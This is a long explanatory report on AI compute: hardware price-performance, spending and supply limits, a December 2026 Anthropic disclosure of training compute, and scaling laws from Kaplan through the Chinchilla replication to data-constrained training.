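Peak speed per dollar can overstate how fast training gets cheaper, because chips also have to fetch numbers from memory, and memory has improved much more slowly. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its main memory, grew by 23 percent a year, while 16-bit speed grew by 62 percent. Bandwidth per dollar grew by only 8 percent a year. A program limited entirely by memory bandwidth therefore gets cheaper at roughly 8 percent a year, rather than 41 percent. Shorter formats help a little,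 since a 16-bit number takes half as long to move as a 32-bit one.

Large models also need many chips that work together and exchange data. According to Epoch AI, the standard connection inside servers, PCI Express, went from 32 to 128 gigabytes per second between 2011 and 2023, or about 12 percent a year. Nvidia's NVLink reached 900 gigabytes per second on the H100. Such links add to the cost of a cluster but aren't counted in a chip's peak speed.

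These delays are much of the reason utilization stays well below 100 percent. The peak is also somewhat optimistic, because Nvidia calculates it at a clock speed that a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats. As arithmetic outpaces memory, engineers have to work harder each generation to keep utilization from falling.

Most of the estimates also leave out electricity, cooling and buildings. If chips make up half the cost of computation and the other costs per operation stay fixed, a 49 percent increase in computation per dollar spent on chips yields only 20 percent more computation per dollar overall. But some of those other costs fall as well. Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that operations per unit of energy doubled every two years, which is nearly as fast as price-performance. Individual chips still draw more power than they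 used to, with Nvidia's fastest going from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

A chip's price also includes its designer's profit. Epoch AI uses the market price for Nvidia's chips, but for Google's and Amazon's it uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. This makes the in-house chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. It also means that a shift in spending from Nvidia to in-house chips would raise measured price-performance without any technical progress. A laboratory that owns its chips does save money, but the saving happens only once, so it doesn't sustain growth in price-performance.

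None of these figures measures the price of using AI. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of running models at a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, but the drop comes from better models and software as well as cheaper hardware.

### Whether the trend can last

Asterisk gives two physical reasons to expect transistors to stop shrinking around 2030. The first is that a transistor is a switch, and the energy needed to flip it falls as it shrinks. Once that energy is close to that of random thermal motion, the switch will turn on and off by itself. The second reason is that manufacturers print circuits with light, which can't produce details much smaller than its wavelength. The head of the semiconductor industry's planning group expected printing to reach that limit around 2029.

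Rising costs may matter sooner than physical limits. Bajarin (2026) argues in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that the cost per transistor, flat for years, is now rising in the newest processes at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. Sims reports in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* that a silicon wafer made with one of those processes costs about 66 percent more than one from the previous generation. To keep the cost per transistor from rising, TSMC would have to fit about 66 percent more working transistors on each wafer. According to the consultancy Simon-Kucher, a current chip-printing machine costs about $220 million and its successor about $380 million. The number of companies making leading-edge chips has fallen from a dozen in 2000 to three now.

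Sceptics of these warnings can point to many similar ones that proved wrong. Predictions that Moore's law was about to end were already an industry joke around 2000, and transistor density then rose about 300-fold over two decades. That is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but it doesn't show that the trend will continue. Growth in single-processor speed had looked just as dependable until it broke down in about 2004.

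Better evidence for continued progress is that price-performance kept growing for more than a decade after transistors stopped getting cheaper. Nvidia slides published by the National Academies suggest how. They break down a roughly 5,000-fold gain in the speed at which a single chip runs AI models, over 12 years:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 32 | 5.0 |
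| Complex instructions, including those for tensor cores | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Better manufacturing processes | 3 | 1.6 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |
| Larger chips | 2 | 1.0 |

Better manufacturing accounted for fewer than two of the 12 doublings, so an end to shrinking transistors would directly remove only a small part of the past trend. But much of the rest looks hard to repeat. Without the new formats, instructions and sparsity, the gain is sixfold in 12 years, or 16 percent a year. Launch prices rose about as fast, so speed per dollar would be almost flat, much like the 3 percent a year for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the P100 and Blackwell Ultra. The breakdown probably understates the role of manufacturing, because tensor cores use transistors that older processes couldn't have fitted on a chip. Even so, a forecast of 40 or 50 percent a year for another decade assumes that designers will find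 new improvements as large as the ones they have used up.

Asterisk estimates that chips designed for a single purpose could be up to ten times as fast, and that stacking circuits in layers could raise transistor density at least tenfold by 2030. But stacking creates heat that is difficult to remove, and in 2023 memory makers were struggling to go beyond 12 layers. Putting more silicon in a package also doesn't necessarily save money. Nvidia's Blackwell chips join two pieces of silicon in one package, which makes each package faster, but the buyer pays for both pieces. Smaller pieces do have fewer defects than one large one, which offsets some of that cost.

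Asterisk's scenarios differ widely after 2030. In the pessimistic one, peak speed per chip rises 100-fold between 2022 and 2030 and then stops. In a moderately likely one, layered designs keep Moore's law going, and the total gain reaches 100,000-fold by 2040. Both scenarios describe speed per chip, so if each new generation costs more, as Nvidia's have, price-performance will grow more slowly than speed.

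## Spending on training and how long it can grow

Training compute has grown far faster than hardware has improved. According to Epoch AI figures in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, the compute used to train the most capable language models of their time has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Computation per dollar improved by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5 a year. Developers made up most of the difference by spending more, so future growth depends mainly on how much more they can spend.

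### From "AI and Compute" to the current trend

According to AI Impacts, OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold in total. Doubling every 18 months, the version of Moore's law that OpenAI used for comparison, would have given only a 12-fold increase. OpenAI tried to count the operations each run performed rather than use the hardware's peak speed. It chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, so the trend describes the largest published runs rather than typical ones.

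A doubling every 3.4 months is 11-fold growth a year, and that pace didn't last. Researchers at Epoch AI later collected data on more than a hundred notable models going back to 1952. They found that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before about 2010 and about every six months afterwards, or fourfold growth a year.

Heffernan reports that Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into three factors. The last column shows each factor's share of the total number of doublings.

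| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per cluster | 1.7 | 42% |
| Longer training runs | 1.5 | 32% |
| Faster chips | 1.4 | 26% |
| All three | 3.6 | 100% |

The product is somewhat below the four- to fivefold trend, perhaps because the two estimates cover different models and periods.

Speed per dollar grows more slowly than speed because faster chips cost more. If chip prices rise 15 percent a year, as launch prices did in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, a 1.4-fold annual gain in speed is only a 1.2-fold gain in speed per dollar. Longer runs also cost more, because the chips can't do other work in the meantime. On these figures, spending on a run rises 2.9-fold a year, and cheaper computation accounts for only about a sixth of the growth in training computation.

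Of the three factors, run length will probably stop growing first. If it grows 1.5-fold a year, runs go from three months to a year in less than three and a half years. A developer who starts a very long run is also stuck with the chips and methods available at the start, and a competitor who starts later with better ones may finish first. If runs stop getting longer, the other two factors give growth of about 2.4-fold a year.

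AI supercomputers have grown at a similar rate. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public data on more than 500 systems and found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the performance per chip each rose 1.6-fold a year. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity, though the largest systems are the hardest to hide.

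### Predictions that the money would run out

Spending on training can't outgrow the economy forever. Carey (2018) and Lohn and Musser (2022) both argued that compute therefore could not outpace Moore's law by such a wide margin for many years. Lohn and Musser projected costs by assuming that compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months and that computation would not get any cheaper.

Those assumptions, applied to OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, give a largest training run of about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2026. If GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP cost $100 million, that run would cost about $10 trillion. The OpenAI trend therefore could not last, and growth has slowed to four- or fivefold, which is much easier to pay for.

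In 2022, Epoch AI's researchers repeated Carey's analysis using their own slower trend of a doubling every six months. They considered three cases for when growth would return to roughly the older rate of a doubling every 20 months.

| Case | Time for computation to get ten times cheaper | Extra years from specialized hardware | End of the fast trend | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | very few | about 2030 | 75% |
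| Middle | 7 years | 3 | about 2034 | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | about 2040 | 5% |

Hardware has since improved faster than in the case the researchers gave most weight. That case, a tenfold price fall in 12 years, implies that compute per dollar grows 21 percent a year. The middle case implies 39 percent, which is nearer to most recent estimates. The largest model was projected to use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 5 × 10²⁸ in 2030, which implies roughly 3 × 10²⁶ in 2026.

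None of the three dates has arrived, so spending through 2026 can't settle which is right. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118 percent more than a year earlier. Over the first nine months of 2026, their investment equalled 2.3 percent of US GDP, up from 1.33 percent in 2025. At all of them except Microsoft, it exceeded the cash the business generated, so further growth requires borrowing or other outside money.

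A single training run still costs very little by comparison. At GPT-4's price per FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $480 million, and less on newer chips. If that cost tripled every year, it would take almost seven years to reach $1 trillion. Carey's argument was about the cost of the largest run, but the industry as a whole has run into financial limits first because it buys chips for much more than training.

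If budgets did stop growing, compute would still grow as fast as price-performance. If that growth were 1.4 times a year, a tenfold increase would take almost seven years, compared with less than two at recent rates. Growth may be even slower, because chip designers fund research from sales, and flat sales would leave them less to spend on the next generation. Weaker demand would also reduce their profit margins, which would lower chip prices once but not continue to lower them each year.

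### Physical limits and the supply of chips

Researchers who ask whether compute can keep growing until 2030 usually consider electric power, chip production, training data and communication delays between distant chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as plausible that bottlenecks in data or energy will slow progress before 2030, but also that progress will continue at its present rate or accelerate.

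Power demand grows because chips gain speed faster than efficiency. The leading supercomputers became 2.5 times as fast each year but only 1.34 times as energy-efficient, so their power demand rose almost 1.9-fold a year. According to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, a summary of Stanford University's AI Index 2026, AI data centres used about 29.6 gigawatts worldwide in late 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The AI chips used only 11.8 gigawatts, and cooling, networking and other equipment used the rest. If the total grew 1.9-fold a year, it would approach 700 gigawatts by late 2030. Local opposition may also make sites harder to find. Understanding AI notes that many candidates in the November 2026 US elections campaigned against data centres.

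Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, rather than the processors themselves, as the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging joins the two. Manufacturers can relieve both bottlenecks by building more capacity, but that takes time and depends on their confidence that demand will last.

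The data limit depends on how developers use extra compute. If training compute grew fourfold a year for ten years from Chinchilla's level, training would require 1,400 trillion tokens. But developers can also repeat text, generate it with other models, or put more of the compute into reinforcement learning.

Delays matter because training proceeds in steps, and each step must finish before the next can begin. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, combine their results and adjust the weights. With 60 million tokens per step, the 1,400 trillion tokens would take 23 million steps, or about one a second for nine months. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre and return, so a single exchange per step between distant sites adds little time. But chips that share the work of one layer must exchange results many times per step, so they have to be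 close together. Larger batches mean fewer steps, although beyond some size the extra text in each batch improves the model little.

Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed. In October 2026, Juniewicz and You of Epoch AI reported that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived just as ChatGPT had created a rush of demand. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The supply of Google's chips has been growing faster. The total computing power of those shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Quarterly figures are somewhat rough because Epoch AI has to spread some companies' sales evenly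 over periods that don't match calendar quarters.

The 2.5-fold rate refers to peak speed, which matters less than memory for running models. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's figures, compares all chips sold by mid-2026 with the total a year earlier. Peak 8-bit speed rose 2.6-fold, but the capacity to run AI agents on long documents rose an estimated 4.6-fold, mostly because of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In a test with a real model, the newest of those chips achieved about half the estimated throughput.

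### Why total compute is not training compute

A leading laboratory can expand faster than chip supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute thus grew about fourfold a year, reaching 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute. Anthropic had perhaps a million H100 equivalents, and the two companies together held 15 to 20 percent.

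Epoch AI gives the example of two laboratories that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80 percent within five years. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with the October figure, they would reach that share in three years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply. For it to keep quadrupling each year, the whole industry's investment would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even with chips improving 1.5-fold a year. Investment of $1 trillion in 2027 would then grow to $19 trillion in 2030, well over a tenth of the world's annual output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

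But these totals cover everything a laboratory does with its chips: experiments to find out which methods work, training models that it never releases, final training runs, and serving users. Heffernan puts inference at about two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026.

The final run can be a very small part of the total. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at peak. At 40 percent utilization, a million of them would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. Completing the same run in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips, or 3 percent as many.

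Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at GPT-4's price per FLOP would cost about 5 percent of that quarter's spending.

A laboratory's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its training runs. The total can quadruple while the runs barely grow, if the new chips are used to serve users and run experiments. A laboratory that has been using 3 percent of its chips for a final training run could also use 30 percent for the next one, increasing training compute tenfold without buying more chips.

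### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have had to estimate it. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which replies to a proposal from OpenAI and mainly discusses pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP include some that set new performance records.

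Kaplan added that many of the models used much less, and that public estimates had usually been too high. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and another author of the 2020 paper, said that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so a large hidden stage of post-training can't explain the low number.

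According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish concluded that a law covering only models above 10²⁶ FLOP may miss some very capable ones. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not be typical of the industry.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov says that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov had earlier estimated 3 × 10²⁶ for the smaller Opus 4 models but later revised that figure, which shows how uncertain such estimates are. Outsiders start from what a company charges for a model, guess its profit margin and how efficiently its chips run, and work back to the number of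 active parameters per token. They then guess the number of training tokens per parameter and apply the rule of six.

| Guess for the Opus 4 models | Active parameters | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disclosure | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| After the disclosure | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Training compute grows with the square of the parameter count, because the number of tokens is a multiple of the number of parameters. Reducing the parameter count by about 29% therefore halves the compute, and halving the tokens per parameter halves it again.

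Earlier evidence also suggested that Claude models were small. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a correction by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). At GPT-4's price per FLOP, that would buy roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger, and the new figure allows for almost tenfold growth since then.

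The training-compute trend is much less reliable for recent models than for earlier ones because companies now disclose less. OpenAI and DeepMind published enough about GPT-3 and Chinchilla to calculate their training compute, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would make the trend line too high without changing its slope, but overestimates that grew as companies became more secretive would make the slope too steep.

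A comparison with GPT-4 suggests how large the error could be. Three years of four- to fivefold annual growth from its 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would give 1.3 to 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP represents growth of only 1.7-fold a year. Nesov considers 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP possible for the first version of Fable, or growth of about 2.4-fold a year, close to the rate for supercomputers. These comparisons mix two companies, and another laboratory may have trained a much larger model. Still, they show that a developer could reach the frontier in 2026 with less than a tenth of the compute the trend implied.

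The correction partly cancels out in a forecast of effective compute. If training compute grew 1.7-fold a year instead of fourfold, forecasters would have overestimated its growth over three years by a factor of about 13. That much of the improvement they would have credited to compute must have come from better algorithms, better data or other changes in training.

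## Scaling laws: how prediction error falls with compute

Forecasters who have estimated training compute must then predict the loss it will produce. AI developers face the same problem on a shorter timescale. They can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they choose its size and settings by experimenting on much smaller models. Scaling laws are derived from those experiments.

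Researchers first train dozens or hundreds of small models with the same method and data, varying only the size of the model and the length of training. They record each model's final loss and plot it against compute, with both axes logarithmic. If reducible loss follows a power law, then

log(L − E) = log k − α log C

and the points lie on a straight line with slope −α. The researchers fit that line, extend it to the compute of the planned run and read off the loss. The awkward part is the irreducible loss, E, which they have to estimate from the same points. Small models are a long way above the floor, so their losses contain little information about where it is.

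### Kaplan and colleagues' law

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and learned from up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found three power laws, each of which applies when only one resource limits the model's performance.

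| Limiting resource | Law | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | loss falls 16% |
| Training tokens (D) | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | loss falls 20% |
| Compute in FLOP (C) | L = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050 | loss falls 11% |

None of the laws includes an irreducible loss, because the measured losses showed no sign of levelling off. At a given number of parameters, varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. If the network's shape mattered more, a forecaster would need to know the design of future models as well as their compute.

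The compute law assumes that developers divide their budget well between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into size, so a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. They also advised stopping training when the loss was still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach. Reaching the same loss with a smaller model, trained to within 2 percent of its own eventual loss, would take almost three times the compute.

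This advice creates the contradiction that led them to expect a breakdown near 10²⁴ FLOP. If the number of tokens grows that slowly, the data law implies that loss can fall no faster than C^(−0.03), while the compute law predicts that it falls as C^(−0.05). The two curves cross at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. Beyond that point, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data could support. Kaplan and colleagues guessed that 1.7 might be close to the irreducible loss of natural language. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69, but the two teams divided text into tokens differently, so the close match is partly luck.

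### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues set out to find the best split between parameters and tokens, and estimated it in three ways from more than 400 models. They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each and picked out the lowest loss at every level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size within each, which gave U-shaped curves with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted the formula

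L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

to all the results. By each method, parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion.

A compute exponent follows from the formula with a little calculus. A developer with a fixed budget C can afford D = C/(6N) tokens. Enlarging the model shrinks the size penalty A/N^α, but it leaves fewer tokens, which raises the data penalty B/D^β. Loss is lowest where a small change in N makes no difference, which happens when

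α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows, so N^α grows in proportion to D^β. Combining this with C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)), L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

Hoffmann and colleagues' precise values of 0.3392 and 0.2849 give a compute exponent of 0.155, so ten times the compute removes 30 percent of the reducible loss.

This exponent is about three times Kaplan and colleagues' 0.05, but it applies only to the reducible part of the loss. At 10²⁰ FLOP, which is within the range of the 2020 experiments, the Chinchilla formula gives a best loss of 2.55, about a third of it reducible. Total loss near that scale therefore falls with an exponent of about a third of 0.155, or roughly 0.05, almost exactly what Kaplan and colleagues measured. The two laws diverge with more compute, because less of the loss is reducible.

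Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement about model size mainly to the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step. Developers normally lower it gradually and time the decline to finish when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and took the losses for shorter training from partway through long runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have achieved. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann and colleagues' had more than 500 million.

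Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice directly. With 10²¹ FLOP, a model of 2.8 billion parameters reached a lower loss than one of 4.7 billion, which is close to the size the 2020 law recommends. Chinchilla used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times the tokens. According to the formula, that reallocation alone removed 17 percent of Gopher's reducible loss.

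### What the replication changed

The mistakes that Besiroglu and colleagues found affect only the fitted formula, not the other two methods. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this.

There had been two warning signs. The original formula implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, yet Chinchilla had trained on 20, in line with the other two methods. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported one exponent as lying between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have taken about 600,000 training runs. They had probably done fewer than 500. The revised formula is

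L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it brings the recommended ratio back to about 20. Its compute exponent is 0.178, so reducible loss falls faster than in the original, by 34 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. But it falls towards a higher floor. The table shows the lowest loss that each formula allows when the developer divides compute optimally.

| Training compute | Original: total loss | Original: reducible loss | Revised: total loss | Revised: reducible loss |
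|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.55 | 0.86 | 2.55 | 0.74 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.90 | 0.21 | 1.96 | 0.14 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.79 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 0.06 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.74 | 0.05 | 1.84 | 0.03 |

The original and revised formulas agree at the scale of a small experiment, but their predictions differ more as compute grows. The original predicts that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP reaches a loss of 1.79, which is lower than any amount of compute could reach under the revised formula. Reaching a loss of 1.90 takes 10²⁴ FLOP under the original formula and 2.1 × 10²⁵ under the revised one. If compute grows fourfold a year, a forecaster using the original constants would expect that loss about two years too early.

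The revised constants are uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues had to infer each loss from the colour of a point on a chart, a method precise to about 0.01. They also left out five unusual runs with very few tokens for their size. Including them raises the estimated floor from 1.82 to 1.89. That increase of 0.07 is larger than the reducible loss the revised formula predicts at 10²⁶ FLOP. The best ratio of tokens to parameters at that scale could be anywhere from 4 to 40.

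### Predicting GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a scaling law that accurately predicted the loss of a much larger model. OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest of them took about 2 × 10²¹. OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss to the results and predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began, without using partial results from the run. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the extrapolated curve.

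This is much better evidence than a curve that fits old data well, because OpenAI made the prediction before it knew the result. But nobody outside the company saw the prediction in advance, and a company has less reason to publicize one that fails. An open project called Marin has since avoided this problem. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before training a 129-billion-parameter model, and that the finished model had a lower loss. The model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters (here 16 billion) for each token.

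In both tests, OpenAI trained the small models with the same method as GPT-4, and much of the project focused on making training behave predictably at every scale. The company disclosed little about GPT-4's architecture or data, so outsiders can't check exactly how similar the models were. But the tests were meant to confirm that OpenAI's training system worked at full scale, which required keeping the method the same.

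The method will change during the period a ten-year forecast covers. For example, LSTMs were the leading type of language model before transformers appeared in 2017. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens, where there was more earlier text to use. Someone who fitted a perfect scaling law to LSTMs in 2015 would have predicted too high a loss for the models of 2020.

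Mistakes of that kind make a forecast too pessimistic. Developers can always go back to an old method, so an old law gives a rough upper limit on the prediction error they need to accept at a given level of compute, provided that the law still holds there and they have enough data. They may achieve a lower error with newer methods. A ten-year forecast also extrapolates much further than OpenAI's test did. If compute grows fourfold each year, it increases by a factor of about a million in ten years, a hundred times the factor in that test.

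### Tuning, balance and the data mixture

Even with one method, the points stay on the line only if developers train every model well. Hoffmann and colleagues found that loss was noticeably worse when they scheduled the learning rate to decay over a run more than 25 percent longer than the actual one. If the small models are well tuned but the large one isn't, its loss will land above the line. If the small models are badly tuned, the line will be too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

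Marin deals with this by writing the tuning down as a rule. The description of one model in its Delphi series, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, gives a formula for the learning rate, with a correction that halves the rate for every tenfold increase in training tokens. Anyone can rebuild the exact mixture of training data from public sources. According to the title of a write-up listed in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the Delphi laws extrapolate 300-fold beyond the runs used to fit them.

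The laws for compute also assume a good balance between model size and data, but developers often depart from it deliberately. A small model is cheaper to run, so a company expecting many users may train one for much longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Kim, Kotha and colleagues put current practice as high as 2,000 tokens per parameter in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). By the revised formula, training at 100 times the best ratio of tokens to parameters takes about 5.4 times the compute to reach the same loss. If every model in a series has the same imbalance, the line moves up without changing its slope much. But if developers move further from the best ratio each year, loss will fall more slowly than the law predicts.

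Finally, the mixture of data has to stay the same. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, a scaling law typically requires models with the same architecture and training distribution. Some results do hold for other data. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on a different set of web pages and on computer code, the best model size grew as C^0.50 and C^0.53, close to their main result. But the loss itself changes with the data, since code is more predictable than prose. It also changes with the tokenizer, because one that divides text into longer pieces gives a higher loss per token for equally good predictions. A laboratory that changes its data or tokenizer therefore has to fit a new curve.

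### When compute outgrows text

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model sees almost all of its training text only once, which is getting harder to arrange. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while the amount of web text grows by 3 percent. At those rates, the supply of web text would grow by about a third over ten years, while the Chinchilla rule would call for a thousand times as many tokens. In Hoffmann and colleagues' own projections, a 10-trillion-parameter model trained with 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use 216 trillion tokens.

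A shortage of training data would keep the loss well above its irreducible level, however much compute was used. Suppose a laboratory could never find more than the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla. By the revised formula, about half of Chinchilla's reducible loss comes from its limited size and half from its limited data, so even an infinitely large model trained on those tokens would remove only the first half.

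The obvious remedy is to train on the same text several times, in passes called epochs. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study in which up to about four epochs did almost no harm compared with fresh text, and worthwhile gains continued to about 16 epochs and ended at 40. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the usual way to model this, in which the value of each further repetition decays exponentially:

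effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant. If R* is 15, for example, training for four epochs is equivalent to training on 3.7 times as much unique text, and more epochs can never raise that multiple above 16. Under the Chinchilla rule, tokens grow with the square root of compute, so 16 times the tokens would support 256 times the compute, or four years of growth at fourfold per year.

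Even that may be optimistic, because it assumes extra epochs never do harm. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, to imitate a future with far more compute than data. With standard methods, too many epochs or too many parameters made the loss rise again. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The models were overfitting, which means learning accidental details of the training text that don't help with new text. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 study had also seen this, and had removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting its law.

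They then found ways to use the extra compute. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small during training, prevented the overfitting when they made it about 30 times stronger than usual. Loss then fell steadily with model size:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43 (N in billions of parameters)

Compute is not three times as effective here, even though this exponent is three times that of the Chinchilla formula, because the curve reaches its floor sooner with so little text. At 1.4 billion parameters it is within 0.04 of the floor. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the floor to an estimated 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the best result from standard methods. Standard methods would have needed 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. That estimate relies on extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models, but five actual models of 1.4 billion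 parameters matched what standard methods would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the advantage to persist at larger scales, though Chinchilla trained on about a thousand times as many. If the advantage does persist, using data 5.17 times as efficiently would support about 27 times the compute, equivalent to a little over two years of growth at fourfold per year. That is a large gain for a few simple techniques, but a laboratory can make it only once.

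The shortage will probably affect some subjects first. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists good code, mathematics, medical text and languages other than English as especially scarce. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, the averaged predictions of eight models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text scored slightly higher on mathematics benchmarks than those of one model trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion tokens.

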